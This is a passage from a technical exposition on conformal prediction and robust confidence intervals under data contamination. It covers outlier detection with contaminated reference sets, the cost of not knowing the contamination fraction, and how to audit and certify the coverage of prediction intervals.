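and flags it if p is at most α. A larger score means a more unusual transaction. With a clean reference set, the false alarm rate, meaning the probability of flagging a legitimate transaction, is at most α.

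The test flags a transaction exactly when its score exceeds q, the cut-off that split conformal prediction would use, so the false alarm rate is one minus clean coverage. Undetected fraud in the reference set usually has high scores, which raise q. The test then produces fewer false alarms than allowed, but it also has less power, so it detects a smaller share of the outliers.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, quantify this effect. For n₀ clean reference points and n₁ outliers, the false alarm rate is at most

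α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − G),

where G is the average share of the reference outliers with scores no larger than q. The test is conservative whenever G is below 1 − α.

Even a perfect detector loses power this way. Suppose a reference set of 2,500 points contains 75 outliers, all with higher scores than any clean point, and α = 0.02. The cut-off is the 2,451st lowest score, which belongs to an outlier. The test never flags a clean point, but it finds only about two thirds of new outliers because the rest score below the cut-off.

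*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics, where some of the signal may leak into the reference data. The leak reduces sensitivity but does not cause extra false discoveries. According to the paper, false discoveries can increase if the contamination is adversarial, if the leaked events have low scores, or if they also enter the detector's training data. For independent Huber contamination, however, the multiplicative bound still applies to the false alarm rate, so even low-scoring outliers can raise it only slightly.

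To recover the lost power, Bashari and colleagues propose having an expert label a small number of the most suspicious reference points, the m with the highest scores. The analyst then removes only the confirmed outliers. Clean points with high scores stay in the reference set, which avoids the main drawback of automatic filtering. If m is at most α(n+1), the false alarm bound has the same form as before, except that it gains an extra 1/(n₀+1), and n₁ and G now refer to the remaining outliers.

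The experiments used three tabular data sets and six image collections, with 100 random splits of each. In the image tests, the clean points were CIFAR-10 pictures and the outliers came from another collection. The reference set had 3,000 images and the same contamination fraction as the data used to set up the detector. The table shows averages over the six image collections for α = 0.01 and 50 labels. Power is relative to the standard test on the same contaminated data.

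| Method | 1% contamination: power, false alarms | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 1.00, 0.8% | 1.00, 0.5% | 1.00, 0.4% |
| Remove the highest scores without labels | 1.66, 1.7% | 2.79, 2.7% | 4.16, 3.6% |
| Label 50 points, remove confirmed outliers | 1.17, 1.0% | 1.52, 1.0% | 1.79, 0.8% |
| Clean reference set | 1.17, 1.0% | 1.55, 1.0% | 1.96, 0.9% |

The standard test became more conservative as contamination increased. Removing the highest scores without checking them produced the most detections, but only by exceeding the limit on false alarms. Although Bashari and colleagues removed exactly as many points as there were outliers, the false alarm rate reached 3.6 times its target at 5% contamination.

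Labelling 50 points recovered nearly all the lost power at 1% and 3% contamination, and about 80% of it at 5%. With 150 outliers in the reference set, 50 labels could remove at most a third of them. The absolute gains were more modest. With street-number photographs as the outliers and 5% contamination, the standard test found 13.7% of them, the labelling method about 26%, and the test with a clean reference set about 30%.

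The theorem does not cover these results, because α(n+1) was only 30 and the budget was 50. At α = 0.02, where its condition holds, labelling raised power by 38% at 5% contamination, and false alarms stayed at 1.4%. A clean reference set raised power by 67%.

Using the same 50 labels to build a small clean reference set worked much worse. Even if all 50 randomly chosen points are clean, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a test at α = 0.01 can never flag a point.

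## When the contamination fraction is unknown

Using the stricter miscoverage level α(1−ε) requires an upper limit on the contamination fraction ε. Contaminated data cannot provide this limit, because they fit every larger fraction equally well. Not knowing ε can stop confidence intervals from shrinking as the data grow, but it usually widens prediction intervals only slightly.

### Why the data do not determine ε

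Suppose the data come from (1−ε)P + εQ. For any larger fraction ε′, define

Q′ = [(ε′ − ε)P + εQ]/ε′.

Then (1−ε′)P + ε′Q′ is the same distribution as (1−ε)P + εQ. In the sensor network, 5% of the records come from damaged sensors. Someone who believes 10% are contaminated can explain the same records by supposing that half of the contaminated ones look like ordinary readings, and more records would not settle the disagreement.

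The disagreement is harmless here because both explanations have the same clean law P, but it matters when a different ε also allows a different P. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, give a simple example with yes-or-no data. Suppose 10% of the city's records show a failed sensor test. Perhaps all the records are correct and 10% of sensors fail, or perhaps no sensor fails and 10% of the records are wrong. A confidence interval for the failure rate that allows for both possibilities must contain 0 and 0.1, so its length is at least 0.1 however many records there are.

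Data can sometimes rule out small values of ε. If the city knows that working sensors have normal errors with a standard deviation of one degree, a cluster of errors near 20 degrees must be contamination. But no data set can rule out large values, so an upper limit ε_max has to come from elsewhere, such as maintenance records.

An analyst who knows only an upper bound ε_max on the contamination fraction ε can still guarantee validity by building an interval that is valid at ε_max. That interval is also valid for every smaller ε, because every mixture with a smaller fraction is also a mixture with fraction ε_max. It is harder to build an adaptive interval, which becomes shorter when ε is below ε_max.

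### Confidence intervals for a normal mean

Suppose the city wants a confidence interval for θ, the average error of its working sensors, from n readings. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of one degree. If the city knows ε, it can use the sample median. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give the 95% interval

median ± √(2.1π) × (1.36/√n + ε),

which is valid when 1/√n + ε is small. Its length is of order 1/√n + ε, and no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor. The first term is sampling error, and the second allows for the shift that contamination can cause. Calculating the median does not require ε, but stating its margin of error does.

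Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, also take ε as known but don't assume normality. They require only a known upper bound σ² on the clean variance, and allow any contaminated distribution within total variation distance ε of P. Their method produces a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each observation. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval in the sequence contains the mean, so an experimenter can stop collecting data at any time.

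To test a candidate mean m, the method applies a bounded function to λ(X − m) for each observation X, where λ is a tuning constant, and adds up the results. Because the function stays between −log 2 and log 2, no single faulty reading can have much influence. The method rejects m if the total lies further from zero than log(2/α) plus an allowance of

log(1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε)

per observation. The term with σ² allows for ordinary variation and the term with ε for contamination.

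With enough data and ε up to 1/7, these intervals are at most 28σ√ε long with high probability. Wang and Ramdas also show that no valid method can always produce intervals shorter than σ√ε, even if the observed data are clean. For ε = 0.05, this lower limit is 0.22σ. The factor of 28 comes from the proof, and the intervals in their simulations were much shorter. They leave open whether a robust confidence interval requires a known ε.

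Luo and Gao answered this question for normal data. If the city knows only that ε is at most 0.05, the best achievable length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

With clean data, the second term is zero but the first remains. At n = 10,000, it is about 0.33, compared with 0.01 when the city knows that ε is zero. These figures omit constant factors, so the actual interval isn't necessarily 33 times longer. But the length shrinks so slowly that reducing the first term to 0.01 would take e^10,000 readings.

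Luo and Gao also derive a version that keeps track of ε_max:

1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)) + ε_max/√(log(ε_max/ε + e)).

For clean data and ε_max = 0.05, this gives 0.037 at n = 10,000, about four times the figure for known ε. At n = 100 million it gives 0.014, compared with 0.0001 for known ε. The penalty for not knowing ε therefore grows with the sample size. If the city can reduce ε_max to about 1/√n, the penalty is at most a constant factor.

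### An interval built from many quantiles

The adaptive interval combines bounds from many quantiles of the data:

1. Choose a depth t, for example t = 2. A clean reading lies more than two degrees below θ with probability 2.3%.
2. Double this probability and find the corresponding quantile of the readings, here the 4.6% quantile. Add t to it. With clean data, the result is about 0.3 degrees above θ.
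3. Subtract 2/t, or one degree, to obtain a lower bound for θ. Very low faulty readings can only pull the quantile down, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Other faults can raise the quantile only slightly, because they replace at most about 5% of the clean readings.
4. Obtain an upper bound in the same way from the other end of the data.
5. Repeat for every t from 1.6 to a limit that grows with n, and keep the values of θ that satisfy all the bounds.

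With probability at least 1 − α, all the bounds hold at once. A greater depth reduces the allowance 2/t, but if faulty readings outnumber the clean ones at that depth, they can move the quantile far from θ. The bounds remain informative up to the depth t_ε at which the clean tail probability equals ε plus an allowance for sampling error. The interval is at most 4/t_ε long. Normal tails become thin so quickly that t_ε grows only like the square root of a logarithm, which explains the slow rate. The city doesn't need to know t_ε, because the procedure already includes the bounds at that depth.

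With the published constants, the adaptive interval is impractical. The formula gives a 95% interval about 1.2 degrees long for 10,000 clean readings and 0.7 degrees long for 100 million. The median interval with ε set to 0.05 is 0.33 and 0.26 degrees long for the same numbers of readings. The adaptive interval becomes shorter than the median interval only with more than 10^40 readings, so its importance is theoretical, as a proof that adaptation is possible.

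### Why the cost is unavoidable

Luo and Gao prove the lower limit on the interval's length by treating the interval as a test. If a value of θ lies outside the interval, the city can reject the hypothesis that the readings have centre θ and at most 5% contamination. If two centres can produce almost the same data, no test can tell them apart, and a valid interval must usually contain both.

Suppose the data are clean and θ is zero. To imitate them with a centre of r degrees and 5% contamination, the contaminating law needs the density

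q(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r),

where φ is the standard normal density. This formula cannot hold everywhere, because the ratio φ(x−r)/φ(x) grows without limit and q eventually becomes negative. But for r = 0.012, this happens only above about 4.3 degrees, and a sample of 10,000 clean readings has only about a 9% chance of containing such a value. Cutting off the clean distribution there and adjusting q gives a valid contaminating law that 10,000 readings can rarely expose.

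With 100 million readings, the imitation must succeed up to about six degrees, which reduces r only to 0.0086. Over the same range of sample sizes, the width of the ordinary 95% confidence interval for clean data shrinks from 0.039 to 0.00039 degrees.

The result depends heavily on the tails of the clean distribution. For Laplace errors, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|), the corresponding ratio never exceeds e^r, so the imitation is exact whenever r is at most log(20/19), or about 0.051. A valid interval must be at least that long, even with unlimited clean data. The table gives the best order of length for several clean distributions, assuming a small fixed ε_max.

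| Clean errors | Order of length when ε is unknown |
|---|---|
| t distribution | does not shrink |
| density proportional to exp(−\|x\|^β), β ≤ 1 | does not shrink |
| density proportional to exp(−\|x\|^β), β > 1 | (1/log n + 1/log(1/ε))^((β−1)/β) |
| average of k uniform variables | (1/n + ε)^(1/k) |

Normal errors correspond to β = 2 and Laplace errors to β = 1. If ε is known, the order is 1/√n + ε for all of these except a few irregular cases.

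The rate for normal errors also requires knowing the standard deviation exactly. If the city knows it only to within a factor of two, the best interval does not shrink. Nor does it shrink if the contaminated distribution may lie anywhere in a total variation ball, because the contamination can then be a slight shift of the normal distribution.

### How the cost varies between problems

For binomial data, Cho and colleagues let each observation count the successes in m trials with success probability p. When ε is known, the best length is of order

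√(p(1−p)/m) × (1/√n + ε) + (1/m)(1/n + ε).

When only a fixed upper limit is known, it is of order

min{√(p(1−p)/m) × (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/m, p, 1−p} + (1/m)(1/n + ε).

For large m the counts are nearly normal, and the formula resembles the one for the normal case. For single yes-or-no outcomes, the length is roughly the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the interval can still be short when success is very rare or almost certain. If 1,000 sensors all pass a test and ε is below one half, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0.015.

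Cho and colleagues also study random networks in which each pair of nodes is linked with probability p, except that a fraction ε of the nodes have arbitrary links. Estimating p is about as hard as in a comparable binomial problem, but a confidence interval for p cannot adapt to ε at all. Its best length does not decrease as ε falls.

Regression coefficients can avoid the penalty entirely. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study a linear model whose noise comes from (1−ε)N(0, 1) + εQ. Without knowing ε, they obtain an interval for any one coefficient with length of order

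1/√(n(1−ε)²),

which is also the best order when ε is known.

A model with one input, y = βx + z, shows why this works. Dividing by x gives y/x = β + z/x. If x is symmetric about zero and independent of the noise z, then z/x is symmetric about zero for any distribution of z. The ratio y/x is therefore symmetric about the slope β, even if all the noise is contaminated. Huber had to assume symmetric contamination in his original problem, but that assumption is unnecessary here because the symmetry comes from the inputs.

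When there are several inputs, Xie and colleagues first remove the effects of all but one. They then keep every value of β for which the remaining input is nearly uncorrelated with a bounded function of the residuals. The permitted correlation does not depend on ε. In simulations with 20 inputs and up to 80% contamination, coverage stayed above the 95% target.

The theorem requires inputs with light tails and enough variation near zero, and p²/(n(1−ε)⁴) must be small, where p is now the number of inputs. Differencing pairs of observations can make asymmetric inputs symmetric. But the inputs must be clean, and the contamination must not depend on them. If faults can affect both inputs and outcomes, clean data with slope 0 can look exactly like data with slope 0.01 and one third contamination. If faults affect only the outcomes but depend on the input, clean data with slope 0 can look exactly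 like data with slope 0.07 and 40% contamination. In both cases, adaptive intervals cannot shrink to zero.

Restricting the contaminating law can also reduce the cost. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, assume that contamination changes what an instrument measures but not how it measures. A cell sample may contain some cells of the wrong type, for example, while the sequencing machine works normally. Contaminated observations then have arbitrary means but the same normal measurement noise as clean ones. Write σ for the standard deviation of this noise and M for the larger of 1 and log(enε²). The best length is of order

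σ(n^(−1/2) + ε/√M)

when ε is known, and

σ(n^(−1/4) + √ε/√M)

when it is unknown, provided that ε_max is a fixed number below one half and σ is known. For clean data and n = 10,000, the second formula gives 0.1σ, compared with 0.33σ in Huber's model. The noise blurs the contaminating distribution, so it cannot imitate a shifted centre as precisely. If σ is also unknown, the length cannot shrink faster than σn^(−1/8), but it can still shrink.

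An analyst has to choose between the two models in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval with valid coverage under all Huber contamination cannot achieve the shorter length when the contamination is of this milder kind.

In higher dimensions, computation becomes a further obstacle. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, consider d-dimensional normal data with independent coordinates of variance one and ε_max = 0.05. The best diameter of a confidence set is of order √(d/n) + ε when ε is known and

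1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

when it is not. For a million clean observations in 100 dimensions, these formulas give 0.01 and 0.33.

The optimal set combines one-dimensional bounds in every direction, which is computationally infeasible. Diakonikolas and colleagues found a practical alternative that reweights the observations until their moments up to degree m match those of a normal distribution. This method adds 1/√m to the set's diameter and needs d^O(m) observations and computing time. They also prove that statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages of the data, cannot do substantially better without an exponential number of queries. For point estimation, by contrast, fast algorithms reach the best accuracy without knowing ε.

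### Why prediction intervals lose so little

Prediction intervals have no comparable difficulty with small contamination. The following comparison is a derivation from results given earlier, not a theorem from these papers. Suppose the official knows only that ε is at most ε_max and calibrates at the level α(1−ε_max). By the multiplicative bound of Barber and colleagues, her intervals miss a reading from a working sensor with probability at most

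α(1−ε_max)/(1−ε) ≤ α

for every ε up to ε_max. With α = 0.1 and ε_max = 0.05, she uses the 90.5% quantile of the calibration errors instead of the 90% quantile. If the data turn out to be clean, coverage is 90.5% and the interval is 3.34 degrees long instead of 3.29. She doesn't need normal errors or a known standard deviation for the guarantee.

The table shows the cost of caution when a large calibration set is in fact clean.

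| Upper limit ε_max | Quantile used | Extra length, normal errors | Extra length, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.10 | 91.0% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 92.0% | 6.4% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 95.0% | 19% | 101% |
| 0.90 | 99.0% | 57% | 908% |

The official still faces the same ambiguity as an analyst estimating a mean. Even if her calibration errors look perfectly normal, 5% of them may be contaminated. The correct 90% margin for working sensors could then be between 1.46 and 1.67 degrees, and more data would not narrow this range. But to ensure coverage, she only needs a margin at the upper end, which is close to the 1.64 degrees she would use for clean data.

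The extra length is also small relative to the interval. A prediction interval never shrinks to a point, so a permanent excess of 0.05 degrees adds only 1.5% to its length. A confidence interval for a mean would otherwise shrink to zero as the sample grows, so any permanent excess eventually makes up almost all of its length.

The increase in interval length is this small only when protecting against random faults in the calibration data. On clean data, protecting against an adversary who chooses which 5% of the calibration points to replace lengthens the interval by 19%, and protecting against 5% contamination in later records lengthens it by 18%.

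If the official has no credible upper bound ε_max, she can choose a quantile first and state which contamination fractions it covers. For example, the 95% quantile guarantees 90% clean coverage for every ε up to 0.5, though she still has to judge whether 0.5 is high enough. A wrong guess may reduce coverage only slightly. If she assumes 0.05 and the true fraction is 0.2, clean coverage is still at least 88.1%. But as ε_max approaches one, the miscoverage level approaches zero, and the interval becomes the whole number line for any finite calibration set.

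A higher quantile also has a lower breakdown point, which is 5% for the 95% quantile. An official who doesn't know how common or how large the faults are cannot choose a level that protects both coverage and length.

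## How validity is tested and certified

The official can learn how her intervals perform in three ways. She can run simulations to see what contamination can do to a method. She can audit inspected sensors, which can certify the coverage of one particular set of intervals. She can also check the outcomes that arrive after deployment, which can show that the assumed contamination fraction is too small.

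### What an experiment has to fix

The statement that a method has 90% coverage "under 5% contamination" is incomplete. In the sensor network, the same fault gave coverage of 85.5% or 94.7%, depending on where the faulty readings occurred and what the test point was. An experimenter therefore has to state whether the training and calibration sets are each contaminated, and whether the test points follow the clean law P or the mixture. In Wang's main trimming experiment, for example, only the calibration set was contaminated and the test points followed P, so any loss of coverage came from the calibration set.

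The experimenter also has to choose the contaminating law Q, and an easy choice can hide a serious defect in a procedure. Suppose the city compares three procedures for 90% intervals, using a large calibration set with 8% contamination and test readings from working sensors. The first is standard split conformal prediction. The second uses the corrected level α(1−ε), which is 0.092 here. The third runs at level 0.15 because of a programming error, so it would cover only 85% even with clean data. The table gives the calculated clean coverage and interval length in degrees for three kinds of fault.

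| Procedure | Silent sensors, errors of zero | Newer sensors, standard deviation 0.9 | Sensors 20 degrees too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1%, 3.21 | 89.7%, 3.26 | 97.8%, 4.59 |
| Corrected level | 90.0%, 3.29 | 90.5%, 3.34 | 98.7%, 4.97 |
| Programming error | 83.7%, 2.79 | 84.7%, 2.86 | 92.4%, 3.55 |

If the city tests only with readings 20 degrees too high, all three procedures exceed 90% coverage, and the defective one looks best because its intervals are shortest. The outliers widen its margin enough to make up for its wrong level. Testing with either of the other faults exposes the error, and testing with silent sensors also shows that the standard procedure falls slightly short of 90%.

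A sound test design therefore includes contamination with low scores, contamination with high scores and a realistic case. Zhang and colleagues proved that the first two produce the extremes of coverage for standard split conformal prediction. Other methods can have a different worst case. For example, tests of a filter that discards large errors should also include contamination with errors just below the filter's threshold.

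The realistic case shows how much of this range matters in practice, but it cannot replace the extremes. Wang's experiments with 20% contamination gave clean coverage of 87.09% with low-score faults, 99.98% with corrupted outcomes and 90.06% with census records from other states. These experiments used different data and models, so the differences are not due to Q alone. But someone who saw only the census result might conclude that contamination is harmless, or that it improves coverage if they saw only the result for corrupted outcomes.

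Reports of coverage should also give interval length, because an infinitely long interval passes any coverage test. For instance, the intervals with 99.98% coverage were about twice as long as those at half the contamination fraction.

### How much coverage varies by chance

Each calibration set gives a different margin, so coverage varies even when nothing is wrong. If the scores have a continuous distribution function F, the values F(score) are uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage of a margin at rank k is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which has the distribution

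Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The Beta distribution of split conformal coverage has mean k/(n+1) and variance k(n+1−k)/[(n+1)²(n+2)]. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives this distribution from exchangeability and notes that it depends only on n and α. If scores can tie, the Beta distribution becomes a lower bound on coverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain.

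With 320 calibration points and α = 0.1, the rank is 289 and coverage follows a Beta(289, 32) distribution. Mean coverage is 90.03%, with a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points. Nine out of ten calibration sets give coverage between about 87.1% and 92.6%. About 7% of clean calibration sets give coverage below 87.5%, the lowest average coverage that 20% contamination can cause. One calibration set of this size therefore cannot show whether contamination has reduced coverage.

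Coverage varies more when the calibration set is smaller. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate that with 30 calibration points, a nominal 90% interval has a 15% chance of covering less than 85% of outcomes and a 4% chance of covering less than 80%. Marques calculates that coverage is within one percentage point of 90% with probability 95% only if the calibration set has at least 3,448 points. Coverage within half a percentage point, which is about the largest loss that 5% contamination can cause, requires at least 13,821 points with the same probability.

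An experimenter who knows the clean law can instead average over many calibration sets. With 100 independent repetitions of the 320-point design, the standard error of the mean is 1.67/10 = 0.17 percentage points, so 95% of such experiments give a mean within about 0.33 points of the expected value. These figures assume unlimited test points. With m test points per repetition, the number covered has a beta-binomial distribution, and the variance of measured coverage in each repetition increases by about 0.09/m. The standard error of the mean is then 0.19 points for m = 1,000 and 0.34 points for m = 100.

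Contamination changes the spread as well as the mean. Ramos and colleagues show that a difference between the calibration and test laws transforms the Beta variable without changing the law of the underlying ranks. When all contaminated scores are zero, a margin that covers a share u of the mixture covers

(u − ε)/(1 − ε)

of the clean outcomes. The standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1−ε). At ε = 0.2 it is 2.09 points, which gives a standard error of 0.21 for 100 repetitions. Wang's figure of 87.09% came from exactly this number of repetitions and calibration points. It is about 14 standard errors below 90%, so chance cannot explain the shortfall.

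The shortfall is harder to detect when ε is small. At ε = 0.05, zero-score contamination lowers expected coverage to 89.51% in the 320-point design. A one-sided test at the 5% level, based on 100 repetitions, detects this almost nine times in ten. At ε = 0.01, expected coverage is 89.93%, and about 3,600 repetitions are needed to detect the shortfall four times in five. A finding of "no significant loss" at 1% contamination after 100 repetitions is therefore very weak evidence that coverage has not fallen.

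The first run of such an experiment should use clean data. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend simulating the average coverage expected from the beta-binomial law and comparing it with the observed average, because a mismatch probably means an error in the code. When an experiment compares two methods, both should use the same calibration sets, so that most of the chance variation cancels in the difference between their results.

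With real data, repetitions usually come from splitting one data set in different ways. These splits share most of their points, so the usual standard error is too small. Boruah (2026) gives this warning in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* about a study with 50 random splits of each of five data sets. More splits reduce the variation due to splitting but not the variation due to which data were collected.

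Boruah also examines the common practice of reporting coverage for the worst group. In the smallest data set, with 437 records, each test set had 88 points in four groups of about 22. Even if a method covered all four groups equally well, its lowest observed coverage would be six to ten percentage points below its average by chance. Chance accounted for about half of the 12.4-point shortfall observed for conformalized quantile regression. In the two largest data sets, the effect was only about one point. An analyst who searches for contamination by looking for the sensor type with the lowest coverage has the same problem, and should subtract from the observed shortfall the one that appears in a simulation where all types have equal coverage.

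### Certifying clean coverage

Unlike in a simulation, the official does not know Q for her own data, and she cannot infer an upper limit on ε from them. If her intervals cover 92% of new records from the same contaminated source in the long run, clean coverage is at least 91.6% when 5% of the records are contaminated, but it may be as low as 88.6% when 30% are. She therefore cannot certify 90% clean coverage from contaminated records alone.

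A clean audit sample provides the missing information. Technicians choose sensors at random, confirm that they work, and record new readings from them. The official then counts how many readings fall inside intervals that she fixed beforehand. Given those intervals, each reading is covered with the same unknown probability p, so the number covered out of m is binomial. If M readings are covered, the exact one-sided lower bound L is the value of p at which M or more covered readings would have probability β. Equivalently,

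L = the β-quantile of Beta(M, m − M + 1).

L exceeds the true coverage in at most a fraction β of repeated audits. The certificate applies to the actual intervals and their margin, rather than to an average over calibration sets. It holds however the official built the intervals, even if she filtered the calibration data in a way that invalidates the rank argument.

Suppose 460 of 500 audited readings are covered, and β = 0.05. L is then the 5% quantile of Beta(460, 41), which is 0.897, so the official can state with 95% confidence that clean coverage is at least 89.7%. She cannot certify 90%, although the observed rate is 92%, because intervals with exactly 90% coverage would contain 460 or more of the 500 readings about 7.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that β allows. She would need at least 462 covered readings to certify 90%.

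Missing this threshold is not evidence of under-coverage. The table shows how often an audit of 500 readings certifies 90% coverage.

| True clean coverage | Chance of certifying 90% |
|---|---|
| 90.0% | 4% |
| 91.0% | 15% |
| 92.0% | 41% |
| 94.7% | 99% |

An audit therefore rarely certifies intervals at the level they were designed to reach. In Wang's census experiment, the prediction sets covered 89.94% of cases on average, and audits with 32 to 512 clean records certified 90% coverage in only 2% to 10% of repetitions. If the official's intervals cover 90.5% of clean readings, she needs about 22,000 audited readings for an 80% chance of certifying 90%. It is more practical to certify a slightly lower figure, such as 89%, or to design the intervals for higher coverage. If the intervals can still be changed, it is often better to calibrate them directly on the clean readings than to use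 those readings for an audit.

The certificate covers only the population that the technicians sampled. If they inspected only the easy-to-reach sensors, it does not cover the others.

The certificate also fails if the official uses the audit sample to choose her intervals. Suppose she audits 20 procedures on the same 500 readings and reports the one with the highest count. If each has exactly 90% coverage, each has a 4% chance of reaching 462. If the results were independent, at least one procedure would reach it about 55% of the time. Results from the same readings are correlated, which lowers this figure, but the error rate can still be far above the stated 5%. Adjusting the margin after a failed audit and testing it again on the same readings also raises the error rate.

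One solution is to choose the procedure on one part of the clean data and audit it on the rest. Another is to divide β by the number of procedures, provided the list is fixed in advance. With 20 procedures, β becomes 0.0025, and a procedure that covers 460 of 500 readings is certified at 88.0% coverage instead of 89.7%. The official can then choose any of the 20, because all their bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

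### What coverage after deployment implies about ε

Observed coverage can also test the contamination model itself. With clean calibration data, coverage of new records from the mixture is at least (1−ε)(1−α). If the observed coverage is C, rearranging gives

ε ≥ 1 − C/(1 − α),

apart from sampling error. Suppose the engineer calibrates on 1,000 clean readings and finds that the 90% intervals contain 820 of the next 1,000 records. The formula gives a contamination fraction of at least 1 − 0.82/0.90, or 8.9%.

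This figure has two sources of sampling error. The 820 successes are compatible with true coverage of up to 84.0%, at one-sided 95% confidence. The calibration set may also have produced low coverage by chance, since 5% of sets this size give clean coverage below 88.4%. Allowing for both, the engineer can be at least 90% confident that ε is no less than 1 − 0.840/0.884, or about 5%. If maintenance records suggest that ε is at most 1%, either the records are wrong or something other than occasional faults has changed.

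The formula gives only a minimum for coverage. Intervals may also contain many of the contaminated outcomes, so coverage can be 90% or more at any ε. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict the strength of steel, gives a simple example. If a model's absolute error is always one, an interval with a margin of one still covers the outcome even when every new input comes from an unfamiliar region.

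Volkov and colleagues suggest monitoring a rolling estimate of coverage, with 85% as one possible trigger for an investigation. For 90% intervals, ε must be at least 5.6% to lower true coverage to 85%. The false-alarm rate depends on the window size. With 100-record windows, the estimate for intervals with exactly 90% coverage falls below 85% in about 4% of windows, so frequent checks will produce false alarms.

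### The steel study

Volkov and colleagues also report a much larger loss of coverage. They analysed benchmark results in which a model predicted the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment, and conformalized quantile regression supplied nominal 90% intervals. Each evaluation withheld from the model either random records, whole grades of steel, whole families of related steels, or all records from one source. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

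| Withheld for testing | Coverage | Average length (MPa) | Minimum ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 | 0 |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 | 0.08 |
| Whole families | 76.1% | 385 | 0.15 |
| Whole sources | 37.6% | 412 | 0.58 |

For withheld sources, coverage was 52.4 percentage points below the nominal level. If P is the distribution of the records used for calibration, then at most 0.376/0.9, or 42%, of the test records can be draws from P. The majority, at least 58%, must come from elsewhere. If the calibration data were also contaminated, with the same fraction ε as the test data, coverage would be at least 1 − α − ε, so ε would still have to be at least 0.524.

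Every test record in the study came from a source that the model had never seen, so the whole test distribution could differ from the calibration distribution. The value 0.58 is the smallest share of the calibration distribution that would have to be replaced to produce the observed coverage, averaged over the withheld sources. It is not the share of incorrect measurements, and it assumes that the calibration records were a random sample of the records from the remaining sources.

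Coverage alone cannot distinguish a familiar population with a few faults from one made up entirely of unfamiliar groups, so the test's design has to be checked even when the numbers look compatible with Huber's model. The minimum ε of 0.08 for withheld grades could describe the first case, but this test also consisted entirely of unfamiliar groups.

Interval length was a poor indicator of the increase in prediction error. Average length grew by only 9% between the random split and the source holdout, while the root mean squared error of the benchmark's gradient-boosting model rose from 114 to 277 MPa.

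Chance does not explain the shortfall, but coverage for a new source of steel could still be much higher or lower than 37.6%. The standard error of coverage would be only 1.2 points if the 1,636 records were independent. However, records from one source can share measurement methods and types of steel, so the effective sample is much smaller. Volkov and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in 12 groups. Across 20 repetitions, coverage averaged 90.6% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when they withheld random observations, and 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.5 points when they withheld two whole groups.

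A stricter level based on a small ε would not solve this problem. An engineer who can measure some steel from the new source can calibrate on those measurements instead. They are exchangeable with later measurements if both are random samples from that source. Thirty measurements would restore average coverage of at least 90%, although, as with any calibration set of this size, there is a 15% chance that coverage falls below 85%.
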